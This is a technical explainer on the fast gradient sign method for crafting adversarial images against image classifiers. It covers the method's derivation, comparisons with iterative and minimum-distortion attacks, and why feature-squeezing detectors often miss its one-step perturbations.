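# The fast gradient sign method, and why some detectors miss its one-step perturbations

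## Adversarial examples and the detectors built to catch them

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label, such as "cat" or "7". Most are neural networks, long chains of simple arithmetic whose parameters are learned from labelled pictures. In the early 2010s, Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that a small, deliberate change to a picture, often too slight for a person to notice, could make such a network return the wrong label. The altered picture is called an adversarial example. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which is among the least computationally demanding ways to make one. A detector is a test that runs alongside the classifier and is meant to flag adversarial examples before anyone acts on the label.

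### What a classifier computes

A network receives a picture as a list of numbers between 0 and 1, with one number per pixel for a grey image and three (red, green and blue) for a colour image. Researchers in this field often use three collections of pictures. MNIST holds 70,000 small grey images of handwritten digits. CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 colour images, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes. ImageNet is a collection of photographs that researchers usually sort into 1,000 classes.

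The network produces one raw score, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1, which researchers read as probabilities. The predicted label is the class with the highest probability, and that probability is the model's confidence. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the predicted class changes.

The loss measures how wrong a prediction is. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the true class. If a picture of a cat gets a probability of 0.9 for "cat", the loss is about 0.11; if it gets 0.1, the loss is about 2.30. Training adjusts the model's parameters to lower the average loss, whereas an attacker keeps the parameters fixed and changes a picture to raise the loss on that picture.

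The gradient of the loss with respect to the input shows how to change a picture to raise the loss. It has one entry for each value in the picture, giving the rate at which the loss would rise if that value increased while the others stayed fixed. If an entry is +2, raising the value by 0.01 adds about 0.02 to the loss; if it is −2, lowering the value by 0.01 has the same effect. These estimates are reliable only for small changes because the network's response is nonlinear. Backpropagation, which is also used in training, computes all the entries in one backward pass.

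### What counts as an adversarial example, and how large the change is

Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, take a picture that the model classifies correctly, change it by a limited amount, and call the result adversarial if the model misclassifies it. The limit stands in for whether a person would still see the same object, which nobody can compute. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce one particular label.

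Researchers measure the change in three main ways. If an attack turns a picture of three grey pixels with values 0.50, 0.20 and 0.80 into one with values 0.53, 0.20 and 0.76, the changes are +0.03, 0 and −0.04.

- The L∞ size is the largest single change, 0.04.
- The L2 size is the Euclidean length of the change, √(0.03² + 0.04²) = 0.05.
- The L0 size is the number of values changed, 2.

The L0, L2 and L∞ measures can differ on which of two changes is bigger. Moving all three pixels by 0.03 gives a smaller L∞ size (0.03) but a slightly larger L2 size (about 0.052) and a larger L0 size (3). In a real image with thousands of values, the L2 size can be much larger than the L∞ size. Carlini and Wagner (2016) caution in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that no such measure matches human perception perfectly.

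### Two families of attack

*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) divides gradient-based attacks by what they optimise. Some aim to maximise error within a fixed perturbation budget, while others search for the smallest change that alters the label.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), the basic iterative method (BIM) and projected gradient descent (PGD) all limit the change to any single input value to a budget, ε. FGSM computes the gradient once and shifts every value by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss. BIM takes many smaller steps, recomputing the gradient after each one and clipping the result to stay within the budget. PGD works the same way but usually starts from a random point within the budget. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treat FGSM and PGD as attempts at the same problem,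 finding the allowed change that makes the loss highest. When they ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images, the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. This suggests that many steps get close to the highest loss a gradient-based attack can reach, while FGSM's single step may fall short of it. Yuan, He and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Examples*, note that where computation is heavy, as in reinforcement learning, a one-step attack may be the only practical choice.

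DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack (CW) are minimum-distortion attacks. DeepFool (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) treats the classifier as linear around the current picture, moves to the nearest point where that linear classifier would change its answer, and repeats until the real classifier's label changes. It then lengthens the total change by 2% so that the picture crosses the decision boundary. CW minimises the weighted sum of the change's size and a penalty that stays positive until the attack succeeds, and searches for the weighting that gives the smallest successful change. It has L2, L∞ and L0 versions. Neither attack is certain to find the true minimum, so the distance it returns is only an upper bound on that minimum, as *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) explains.

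The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) heavily changes the most influential pixels and stops when the classifier outputs the target label or when the attack reaches a limit on the number of changed pixels. It is closer to the minimum-distortion attacks, except that it keeps the number of changed pixels small.

Xu and colleagues ran all of these except PGD on a CIFAR-10 classifier, with 100 starting images per attack. They targeted CW and JSMA at the next class in the list.

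| Attack | L∞ size | L2 size | Pixels changed | Mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.016 | 0.863 | 99.7% | 84.9% |
| BIM | 0.008 | 0.368 | 99.3% | 95.3% |
| DeepFool | 0.028 | 0.235 | 99.5% | 73.5% |
| CW (L2 version) | 0.034 | 0.288 | 76.8% | 97.9% |
| JSMA | 0.896 | 4.954 | 7.9% | 43.3% |

FGSM's largest single change was smaller than DeepFool's, but its L2 size was more than 3.5 times as large, because FGSM changes nearly every pixel by the full amount allowed, whether or not the label has already changed. BIM's largest change was half of FGSM's, so comparing their rows does not isolate the effect of taking more steps.

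The confidence column also complicates the division into families. A pure minimum-distortion attack leaves the picture just past the decision boundary, where the model's confidence is relatively low, and DeepFool's 73.5% is consistent with this. But CW has a setting that pushes the picture further into the wrong class. Xu and colleagues tuned their attacks to give high confidence where they could, and the model classified their CW examples with more confidence than their FGSM examples. Two papers can therefore both report results for "CW" on quite different kinds of picture.

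### Correcting an input and flagging it

A defence can try to recover the right label, or it can reject the input. To recover the label, it usually transforms the image, for instance by compressing or blurring it, and classifies the result. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) measures how well this works with the destruction rate. Among images that the model classified correctly when clean and wrongly after the attack, this is the share that it classifies correctly again after the transformation.

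Flagging an adversarial example is less demanding than classifying it correctly, because the detector only has to indicate that something is wrong. *Towards Robust Detection of Adversarial Examples* (Pang, Du and colleagues, 2017) describes a system that returns "NOT SURE" instead of a label when it flags an input. A person can then take over, or a drone can fly back to its base.

A method can detect an adversarial image without recovering its correct label, or recover the label without detecting the attack. Suppose an attack makes a model label a cat as "dog", and blurring the picture changes the label to "frog". A detector that compares the model's probabilities before and after blurring can flag the picture, even though the label is still wrong. Now suppose instead that blurring lowers "dog" from 0.51 to 0.48 and raises "cat" from 0.49 to 0.52. The label is now correct, but the same detector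 may let the picture through because the probabilities have hardly changed.

### How researchers score a detector

Nearly every detector computes a single score for each input and flags the input when the score passes a threshold. In feature squeezing, the score is the difference between the model's predictions on an image and on a simplified copy. Density detectors compare the network's internal response to an input with its responses to training images of the predicted class. Other detectors use the model's confidence, or the output of a second network trained on known adversarial examples.

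Suppose a detector gives five clean images the scores 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.9, and four adversarial examples the scores 0.35, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.9. With a threshold of 0.5, it flags one of the five clean images, a false positive rate of 20%, and three of the four adversarial examples, a detection rate of 75%. Raising the threshold to 1.0 removes the false positive but cuts the detection rate to 50%.

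AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on the choice of threshold. It is the probability that a random adversarial example scores higher than a random clean image. Here there are 4 × 5 = 20 pairs, and the adversarial example scores higher in 17 of them, so the AUROC is 0.85. Random guessing gives 0.5. A value near 0 means that the detector ranks the inputs almost exactly backwards. When Pang and colleagues used low confidence to flag adversarial examples on CIFAR-10, BIM examples gave an AUROC of 0.0, because the model was more confident about them than about clean images.

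A detector with a good AUROC can still raise too many false alarms to be useful. If a service receives 10,000 pictures a day and ten are adversarial, a false positive rate of 5% produces about 500 false alarms a day, and a rate of 1% produces about 100. Recent work therefore often reports the detection rate at a stated low false positive rate; *NeuroTrace* (2026) uses 1%. Xu and colleagues set their threshold so that no more than 5% of the clean images in their training set exceeded it. This required no adversarial examples, so the threshold did not favour any particular attack.

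The detection rate also depends on which examples are in the denominator, particularly for FGSM. An attack sometimes changes a picture without changing its label, and Xu and colleagues count these failed adversarial examples separately. A failed example does no immediate harm, though flagging one can give early warning that somebody is probing the system. Failed examples are also harder to detect by comparing predictions, since the predictions may differ little. On MNIST, FGSM succeeded on only 46 of 100 images, while most versions of CW succeeded on all of them. If a detector flagged all 46 successes and a fifth of the 54 failures, its detection rate would be 100% on successful examples and about 57% on all attempts. Papers still word the definition differently, and *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026), which keeps feature squeezing among its baselines, divides by "all adversarial" inputs.

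### Attackers who know about the detector

To compute a gradient, an attacker needs access to the classifier or to a similar substitute model. Attackers differ in whether they know about the detector. An unaware attacker (Xu and colleagues write "static", Pang and colleagues "oblivious") tries to fool only the classifier. An adaptive attacker knows how the detector works and looks for an image that fools the classifier without pushing the detector's score past its threshold.

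Detectors with impressive results can still fail against adaptive attacks. Pang and colleagues tested a version of CW with an added penalty for images that a density detector would score as unusual. On an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network, nearly all the resulting images scored as at least as typical as the median training image, and people could not tell them from the originals. Feature squeezing held up better on MNIST, though only partly. An untargeted adaptive attack succeeded on 68% of images when it could change pixels without limit, and on 1% after Xu and colleagues clipped the changes to 0.3. An attack that searched within that limit from the start might have done better. *GraphRectify* (2026) repeats the now-standard advice to test detectors against attacks that take them into account.

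Standard FGSM has no term for a detector, so its results apply to an attacker who is unaware of the detector. A high detection rate for FGSM is therefore weak evidence of security. A low rate is more surprising, because the attack evaded the detector without being adapted to it.

On CIFAR-10, the best feature-squeezing detector built by Xu and colleagues caught FGSM less often than any of the ten other attacks. On ImageNet, it caught FGSM less often than any of the eight others. On MNIST, the same method flagged every successful FGSM example. One would expect FGSM to be easy to catch, because it is a fast attack that does not minimize the total change to an image. It took 0.02 seconds per image on CIFAR-10, compared with 225 seconds for the L∞ version of CW.

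Changing the detector can also reverse which attack is harder to detect. On one CIFAR-10 network, Pang and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.715 for FGSM and 0.995 for CW when they used confidence as the score. When they used a density score, the AUROC was 0.997 for FGSM and 0.953 for CW. FGSM has also been harder than other attacks for some detectors developed after 2017. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026), it had the lowest AUROC of four attacks on CIFAR-10, at 0.880 compared with 0.982 for PGD.

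## How FGSM builds a perturbation in one step, and what it costs

FGSM needs one gradient, and for each value in the picture it makes one choice: raise it or lower it. The formula is

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇J(x, y))

Here x is the original picture, y is its true label, J is the loss, and ∇J is the gradient of the loss with respect to the picture. The sign function turns each entry of the gradient into +1 if positive, −1 if negative and 0 if zero. The attack therefore discards the size of each entry. The size shows how sensitive the loss is to that pixel, but it does not matter when the only limit is on the largest change to any one pixel.

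### Deriving the formula

Write δ for the change to the picture. The attacker wants the δ that makes J(x + δ) as large as possible, with no entry of δ above ε or below −ε. A deep network offers no simple formula for that maximum, so Goodfellow and colleagues replaced the loss with its linear approximation around x:

J(x + δ) ≈ J(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + g_dδ_d

Here gᵢ is the i-th entry of the gradient and d is the number of values in the picture. J(x) is fixed, so the attacker only has to maximize the sum. Each δᵢ appears in one term and has its own limit, so the attacker can choose each one separately. The term gᵢδᵢ reaches its maximum, ε|gᵢ|, when δᵢ has size ε and the same sign as gᵢ. Adding these maxima gives a total gain of ε(|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |g_d|), which is ε times the L1 norm of the gradient.

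The allowed pictures form a cube in d dimensions, centred on the original picture, with sides of length 2ε. A linear function on a cube reaches its maximum at a corner. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values, so its cube has 2³⁰⁷² corners, a number with more than 900 digits. The signs of the gradient give the corner where the linear function is largest, so no search is needed.

The pattern of changes depends on the kind of limit placed on the attacker. *Empirical evaluation of the Frank-Wolfe methods for constructing white-box adversarial attacks* (Korotkova and Katrutsa, 2025) lists the best linear step for three kinds of limit. If the limit is on the L2 size of the change, the best step is proportional to the gradient, so more sensitive pixels change more. If the limit is on the sum of the absolute changes, the best step puts the whole change into the one value with the largest gradient entry.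 On CIFAR-10 pictures, the paper's one-step attack under this second limit changed exactly one value, while FGSM changed 3,071.9 of the 3,072 on average.

Most implementations finish by clipping the result to the valid range, from 0 to 1. A pixel that is already black cannot get darker, so some values move by less than ε.

### A worked example with four pixels

Suppose a logistic regression model separates sevens from threes using four pixels. It multiplies each pixel by a weight, adds the results to get a score z, and converts z into the probability that the image is a seven, p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The model classifies the image as a seven when z is positive. The input is a picture of a seven, and ε is 0.1.

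| Pixel | Value | Weight | Loss gradient | Change | New value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 2 | −0.76 | −0.1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.2 | −3 | +1.13 | +0.1 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 1 | −0.38 | −0.1 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.3 | −2 | +0.76 | +0.1 | 0.4 |

The original score is 1.2 − 0.6 + 0.5 − 0.6 = 0.5, so the model gives "7" a probability p of 0.62, and the loss is 0.47. For this model, each gradient entry is −(1 − p) times the corresponding weight, or about −0.38 times the weight. After the attack, the score is 1.0 − 0.9 + 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.3. This lowers p to 0.43, raises the loss to 0.85, and changes the label to "3".

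The score fell by 0.8, which is ε times the sum of the absolute weights (2 + 3 + 1 + 2 = 8). The linear approximation predicted that the loss would rise by 0.30, but it rose by 0.38 because the loss curves upwards as the score falls. The approximation still gave the right direction. In logistic regression the loss depends on the picture only through the score, and no other change within the limit lowers the score as far, so FGSM is exact for this kind of model. Only two of the 16 corners change the label, so choosing the four signs at random would rarely have worked.

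Taking signs has an advantage when the model is very confident. The factor 1 − p is then close to zero, which shrinks every gradient entry. An attack that moved in proportion to the raw gradient would barely change the picture, but FGSM still moves each value by ε unless the entries are so small that the computer rounds them to zero.

With real digits, Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression model to tell threes from sevens with an error rate of 1.6%. FGSM with ε = 0.25 raised the error rate to 99%. *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget* (2026) reports that the AUROC of a logistic regression model fell from 0.904 to 0.758 at ε = 0.3. FGSM and PGD gave identical results to four decimal places at every budget, because PGD's extra steps gain nothing when the model is linear.

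### How tiny changes add up

Four pixels needed a change of 0.1 each, which a person would see. Larger pictures need a far smaller change per pixel. If a linear model has n inputs and its weights have an average magnitude of m, FGSM shifts the score by εmn. As long as the weights do not shrink as inputs are added, the shift grows in proportion to the number of pixels, while each pixel still changes by at most ε.

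Suppose ε is 0.007 and m is 0.01. With four inputs, the score moves by 0.00028. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so the score moves by about 10.5, enough to cut a probability of 99% to less than 1%. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. If the weights all have the same magnitude, random signs typically shift the photograph's score by εm√n, or about 0.03.

Goodfellow and colleagues compared random and chosen directions by training a maxout network, whose units each output the largest of several linear functions. After ordinary training, the network misclassified 89.4% of FGSM examples. That error rate fell only to 86.2% when they trained it on images with +ε or −ε added at random to each pixel, but it fell to 17.9% when they trained it on FGSM examples.

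Their best-known demonstration used GoogLeNet, a network that classifies ImageNet photographs. FGSM changed the network's label for a photograph from "panda" to "gibbon" with ε = 0.007, about the smallest difference an 8-bit image can record on the scale GoogLeNet uses. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) reproduces the picture and its confidence figures, 57.7% for "panda" before the attack and 99.3% for "gibbon" after it.

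The same arithmetic explains why FGSM perturbations have a large L2 norm. If all d values change by exactly ε, the L2 norm of the change is √(dε²) = ε√d. We can check this against Xu and colleagues' measurements on three image datasets.

| Pictures | Values (d) | Measured L∞ size | Predicted L2 size, ε√d | Measured L2 size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 0.016 | 0.887 | 0.863 |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 0.008 | 3.10 | 3.009 |
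| MNIST | 784 | 0.302 | 8.46 | 5.905 |

The CIFAR-10 and ImageNet predictions are within about 3% of the measurements. Rounding alone could explain the gap, since an L∞ size printed as 0.016 may be anything from 0.0155 to 0.0165. The MNIST prediction is much too high, probably because of clipping. Most of an MNIST picture is black background, and FGSM can't make a black pixel darker. It altered only 56% of the pixels. Counting just those gives a predicted length of 6.3, and the remaining difference could come from pixels that reached black or white before moving the full step.

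### The linearity explanation

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that adversarial examples arise because deep networks behave almost linearly, whereas researchers before 2014 had suspected extreme non-linearity. Designers build networks from nearly linear parts because such networks are easier to train. If a network behaves almost linearly around a picture, thousands of tiny changes to the picture can add up to a large change in the output, as they do in logistic regression. An attack derived from a linear approximation should then work on deep networks too.

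With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, FGSM gave a simple softmax classifier an error rate of 99.9% and a maxout network an error rate of 89.4%. The maxout network's average confidence on the examples it got wrong was 97.6%, compared with 79.3% for the softmax classifier. A convolutional maxout network misclassified 87.15% of FGSM examples made from CIFAR-10, with ε = 0.1 on rescaled images. An ε of 0.25 is large, but the three researchers argued that people can still read the digits because nearly all MNIST pixels are either ink or blank.

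The success of a linear attack is only indirect evidence that networks are linear. In *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) tested this premise directly. Many networks use ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network is exactly linear within small regions of the input space and bends where one region meets the next. Their algorithm finds every bend along a straight line between two pictures, and they applied it to lines from a picture to its FGSM version.

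The lines crossed many regions, whereas each would have stayed within one if the network were linear between the two pictures. They also had more bends per unit of length than lines in random directions. For one group of normally trained networks, the median ratio was 1.36, and the middle half of the ratios ran from 0.99 to 1.76.

Crossing many linear regions may not matter if the gradient changes only slightly between them, so Sotoudeh and Thakur also compared the gradient at the original image with the gradients along the path FGSM takes. The average error was above 250%, and they concluded that the linear approximation is poor over that distance. They also found that networks trained to resist attacks had up to five times fewer linear regions along the same paths. If near-linearity made networks vulnerable, one would expect the resistant networks to have more.

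These results are strong evidence against the claim that a network is close to linear between a picture and its FGSM version. They are weaker evidence against the more modest claim that the signs of the gradient remain useful for some distance. If the gradient kept all its signs but grew to 3.5 times its original size, it would differ from the original by 250%, and FGSM would still have chosen the best corner. FGSM can succeed without the loss rising in a straight line, as long as the loss at the corner it picks is high enough to change the label.

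### Why one step can overshoot

FGSM takes its full step using only the gradient at the starting point. Suppose that raising a certain pixel increases the loss at a rate of 2 per unit for the first 0.01, then decreases it at the same rate. With ε = 0.03, FGSM raises the pixel by the full 0.03, so the loss rises by 0.02 and then falls by 0.04, ending 0.02 lower than it began. An attack that moved by 0.01 and computed the gradient again would get a gradient of the opposite sign, and could stay near the peak.

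*Adversarial examples in the physical world* reports an attack on Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, using all 50,000 validation images and values of ε from 2 to 128 on a scale of 0 to 255. Even the smallest ε cut accuracy in half. Accuracy then barely changed until ε reached 32, after which it fell slowly to nearly zero at 128.

If the loss had kept rising along the FGSM direction, a budget 16 times as large should have fooled the model on many more pictures. The plateau suggests that the gradient at the original picture reliably predicts how the loss changes only close to that picture. The paper attributes the curve's shape to the added noise, which grows in proportion to ε until even people can't recognise the picture. That explains the final decline well, but the flat stretch before it less well. The paper's later experiments, including those with photographs of printed adversarial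 pictures, keep ε at 16 or below, where people see at most slight noise.

### Taking several steps instead

BIM and PGD repeat the FGSM move with a smaller step, α. If xₖ is the picture after k steps, the next picture is

xₖ₊₁ = clip(xₖ + α · sign(∇J(xₖ, y)))

where "clip" enforces both the budget and the valid range of pixel values. Each gradient takes one forward pass through the network and one backward pass. FGSM computes one gradient, BIM computes one per step, and PGD computes one per step for each random start. In the Inception experiment α was one grey level out of 255, and the number of steps was the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε. For ε = 16 this comes to 20 gradients, compared with one for FGSM.

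BIM did better than FGSM on Inception until ε reached 48, after which larger budgets did not improve BIM's results. Its perturbations were also finer. In Xu and colleagues' MNIST results, both attacks had an L∞ size of 0.302. BIM succeeded on 91% of the images and FGSM on 46%, even though BIM's L2 size was smaller, at 4.758 compared with 5.905. A later BIM step can undo part of an earlier one, so some pixel values change by much less than the limit.

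Taking more steps strengthens an attack only if the steps are large enough. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) reports that PGD with steps of 0.01 was weaker than FGSM against classifiers for two cybersecurity data sets, and overtook it only when the step size reached 0.05. The paper attributes this to clipping at the edge of the budget, but for its larger budget of 0.30, a simpler explanation is enough. Ten steps of 0.01 can change a value by at most 0.10, while FGSM changes it by the full 0.30 in one step.

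### Time per picture

In 2018, Xu and colleagues reported how long each attack took per picture on a computer with one GeForce GTX 1080 graphics card, and how often it succeeded on 100 pictures from each collection.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.002 s, 46% | 0.02 s, 85% | 0.02 s, 99% |
| BIM | 0.01 s, 91% | 0.2 s, 92% | 0.2 s, 100% |
| DeepFool | not reported | 0.4 s, 98% | 60.2 s, 89% |
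| CW (L2 version) | 0.3 s, 99% | 10.4 s, 100% | 20.6 s, 90% |
| CW (L∞ version) | 51.2 s, 100% | 225 s, 100% | 211 s, 99% |

On CIFAR-10, the L∞ version of CW took more than 11,000 times as long as FGSM. This version of CW repeatedly lowers its limit on the largest change, solving a new optimisation problem each time, until it can find no solution. It succeeded 100% of the time, compared with 85% for FGSM. The CW attacks also had the harder task, because they aimed at one particular wrong label.

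On CIFAR-10, BIM fooled the model on seven more pictures out of 100 than FGSM did, with half the perturbation budget. On ImageNet, FGSM's success rate was only slightly lower than BIM's, but the model was much less confident in the wrong labels. Its average confidence in them was 64.0% for FGSM examples and 99.7% for BIM examples, even though BIM again used half the budget.

Newer measurements give much shorter times but the same ranking. In *QShield*, Azimi, Prakash and colleagues (2026) timed attacks on a small convolutional network for CIFAR-10, using a graphics card with only 2 GB of memory. FGSM took 0.00042 seconds per picture, ten-step PGD took 0.00171, DeepFool took 0.153 and the L2 version of CW took 0.255. The L2 version of CW was about 600 times slower than FGSM, compared with about 500 times slower in the older measurements.

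Ten steps of PGD took only four times as long as FGSM on that network, probably because fixed overheads such as handling the data take up much of the time when a network is very small. Azimi and colleagues also attacked networks that contain a simulated quantum circuit, which makes every pass slow. On those networks, FGSM took 0.021 seconds and PGD took 0.210, almost exactly ten times as long.

Computing time also grows with the number of steps on a large modern network. Korotkova and Katrutsa attacked a Vision Transformer with 86 million parameters, which cuts a picture into patches and processes them the way a language model processes words. FGSM took 0.51 seconds per picture, while PGD took 0.52 seconds for one step, 2.09 for five and 4.04 for ten. Because their PGD limited the sum of the changes, its success rates can't be compared with FGSM's, though its times can.

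Speed matters most to people who need adversarial examples in bulk, for instance to train a model to resist them. In *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (2025), fine-tuning with FGSM took a quarter of the time it took with seven-step PGD. This matches the ratio of gradients computed per model update, which is two with FGSM (one for the perturbation and one for the update itself) and eight with PGD. The models fine-tuned with FGSM were nearly as robust as those fine-tuned with PGD. On one data set, a transformer fine-tuned with FGSM lost 0.11% of robustness against ten-step PGD.

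### Success against recent models

In *Evasion Attacks*, Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026) ran FGSM and 20-step PGD at the same budgets on a small convolutional network for MNIST. The table shows the share of pictures the network misclassified, so higher figures mean a stronger attack. With no attack, the share was 1.4%.

| ε | Wrong under FGSM | Wrong under PGD | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
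| 0.02 | 2.3% | 2.4% | 0.1 |
| 0.05 | 5.0% | 6.1% | 1.1 |
| 0.10 | 15.4% | 24.9% | 9.5 |
| 0.15 | 39.8% | 67.5% | 27.7 |
| 0.20 | 72.1% | 94.0% | 21.9 |
| 0.30 | 98.3% | 99.6% | 1.3 |

At ε = 0.02, FGSM and PGD succeed almost equally often, partly because the linear approximation is good over such a short distance and partly because neither attack changes many labels. PGD's 19 extra gradients help most at 0.15, where it fools the network on about 28 more pictures in every hundred than FGSM does. The gap closes again at 0.30, where nearly any perturbation in roughly the right direction is enough to change the label.

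A bigger, more accurate model can lose more accuracy to FGSM than a smaller one. Korotkova and Katrutsa found that FGSM at ε = 8/255 cut the Vision Transformer's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 97.28% to 22.58%, while the much smaller ResNet-56 fell from 94.37% to 50.72%. The transformer works on enlarged pictures with 150,528 values, 49 times as many as the originals. This should help the attacker if small changes to many values add up, but the two networks differ in too many other ways for the comparison to confirm that explanation.

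In direct comparisons, PGD usually lowers a model's accuracy further than FGSM does. In *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction*, Evans, Jandu and colleagues (2026) attacked a ResNet-18 network that had 94.98% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images. At ε = 0.06, FGSM reduced its accuracy to 18.72% and PGD reduced it to zero.

Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026), in *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, attacked five classifiers that distinguish real faces from computer-altered ones. With a budget of 9/255, FGSM succeeded on 71.7% of attempts and four-step PGD on 99.6%. When they made the examples on one classifier and tried them on another, FGSM succeeded on 56.5% and PGD on 89.8%. PGD's three extra gradients per picture raised the success rate by about 30 percentage points in both settings.

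## Feature squeezing and the FGSM examples it missed

A picture usually holds more detail than a classifier needs. People can read a digit in pure black and white and recognise a slightly blurred photograph. Xu and colleagues argued that this extra detail gives attackers more opportunities, and they built a detector that removes some of it. Simplifying, or "squeezing", a clean picture should barely change the classifier's prediction, but squeezing an adversarial one may undo the attack and change the prediction substantially.

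### Three ways to simplify a picture

The simplest squeezer reduces colour depth. An 8-bit image allows 256 shades for each value. To cut this to i bits, the program takes the value on a scale from 0 to 1, multiplies it by 2ⁱ − 1, rounds to the nearest whole number, and divides by 2ⁱ − 1 again. Five bits leave 32 shades. A value of 0.40 becomes 12.4, rounds to 12, and comes back as 0.387. A value of 0.39 also comes back as 0.387, so an attack that lowers the pixel from 0.40 to 0.39 has no effect on the squeezed copy. Rounding can also enlarge a change. If the attack raises the pixel from 0.40 to 0.41, the value comes back as 0.419, so a difference of 0.01 grows to 0.032.

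Median smoothing slides a small window over the picture and replaces each pixel with the median of the values in the window. Suppose a 2×2 window holds 0.10, 0.12, 0.14 and 0.90. The two middle values are 0.12 and 0.14, and the program takes the larger, so the isolated bright pixel (0.90) disappears. This makes the method suited to countering attacks such as JSMA, which change a few pixels drastically.

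Non-local means smoothing replaces each small patch of an image, typically 3×3 pixels, with a weighted average of similar patches from a surrounding area of 11×11 or 13×13 pixels. If the noise averages out to zero, this removes much of it and keeps edges sharp.

### From predictions to a score

For each squeezed copy, the detector computes the L1 distance, which is the sum of the absolute differences between the class probabilities for the copy and those for the original. It ranges from 0, when the predictions are identical, to 2, when the model is certain of one class before squeezing and of another afterwards. Here is an invented example with three classes.

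| Version of the picture | Dog | Cat | Frog | L1 distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 | – |
| 5-bit colour | 0.85 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Median smoothing | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.05 | 1.40 |
| Non-local means | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.90 |

The detector keeps the largest distance, 1.40. Xu and colleagues chose the maximum because they expected different squeezers to work against different attacks, and a defender doesn't know which attack will be used. But the maximum also picks out whichever squeezer damages a clean picture most, so the threshold has to be higher.

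On CIFAR-10, the limit of 5% false positives gave a threshold of 1.1402, so the detector would flag the picture in the example. Without the median filter, the score would be 0.90 and the picture would pass, even though non-local smoothing changed its label from "dog" to "cat".

Half the L1 distance is the amount of probability that squeezing moves from some classes to others, so a detector with a threshold of 1.1402 flags a picture only when more than 57% of the probability moves. The thresholds for the best combinations of squeezers differ greatly between the three collections of pictures.

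| Pictures | Squeezers | Threshold | Clean pictures flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1-bit colour, 2×2 median | 0.0029 | 3.98% | 0.994 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5-bit colour, 2×2 median, non-local means | 1.1402 | 4.93% | 0.957 |
| ImageNet | 5-bit colour, 2×2 median, non-local means | 1.2128 | 8.33% | 0.942 |

The false positive rates come from clean pictures that were not used to set the threshold. On ImageNet, the detector reached its detection rates with a false positive rate well above the 5% target. The detector needs no training beyond the choice of threshold, but on colour pictures it runs the classifier four times for every input.

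### What the detector caught

Xu and colleagues tested the detector on three convolutional networks: a DenseNet for CIFAR-10, a MobileNet for ImageNet and a seven-layer network for MNIST. They ran each version of CW and JSMA twice, targeting first the next class in the list and then the class with the lowest predicted probability. Where the two results differ, the table gives both. All rates cover only successful adversarial examples.

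| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 100% | 20.8% | 43.4% |
| BIM | 97.9% | 55.0% | 64.4% |
| DeepFool | not tested | 77.4% | 78.6% |
| JSMA | 100% | 83.7%, 88.5% | not tested |
| CW (L2 version) | 100% | 100% | 91.5%, 100% |
| CW (L∞ version) | 100% | 98.1%, 100% | 97.9%, 100% |
| CW (L0 version) | 91.1%, 93.8% | 98.1%, 100% | 98.2%, 100% |
| All attacks together | 98.2% | 84.5% | 85.9% |

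On colour pictures, the detector caught nearly every example from the slowest and most sophisticated attacks but missed most of those from the fastest. Xu and colleagues called the low detection rates for FGSM and BIM surprising, and suspected that these attacks change pictures too much for gentle squeezing to undo.

Knowing in advance that the attack was FGSM, and choosing a squeezer to suit it, would not have helped the defender much. The 2×2 median filter caught the most FGSM examples of the 11 single squeezers tested on CIFAR-10, each with its own threshold, but it caught only 18.8%. The 5-bit filter caught none, although it caught 81% of the examples made with the L2 version of the CW attack and aimed at the next class. On ImageNet, the best single squeezer caught 35.8% of FGSM examples. The combined detector caught 43.4% despite its higher threshold, so the squeezers there must have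 caught partly different examples.

### Why a binary filter works on digits

The 1-bit filter turns every pixel value below 0.5 into 0 and every value above it into 1. This barely alters a clean MNIST digit, which is already nearly black and white. With the filter, the model's accuracy on clean test images fell only from 99.43% to 99.33%.

FGSM changed the MNIST pixels by about 0.3. A pixel that starts below 0.2 stays below 0.5, so the filter sets it to 0, and one that starts above 0.8 stays above 0.5, so the filter sets it to 1. The perturbation survives only in the grey pixels in between, mostly along the edges of the strokes. The model classified 92% of the FGSM pictures correctly with the filter and 54% without it.

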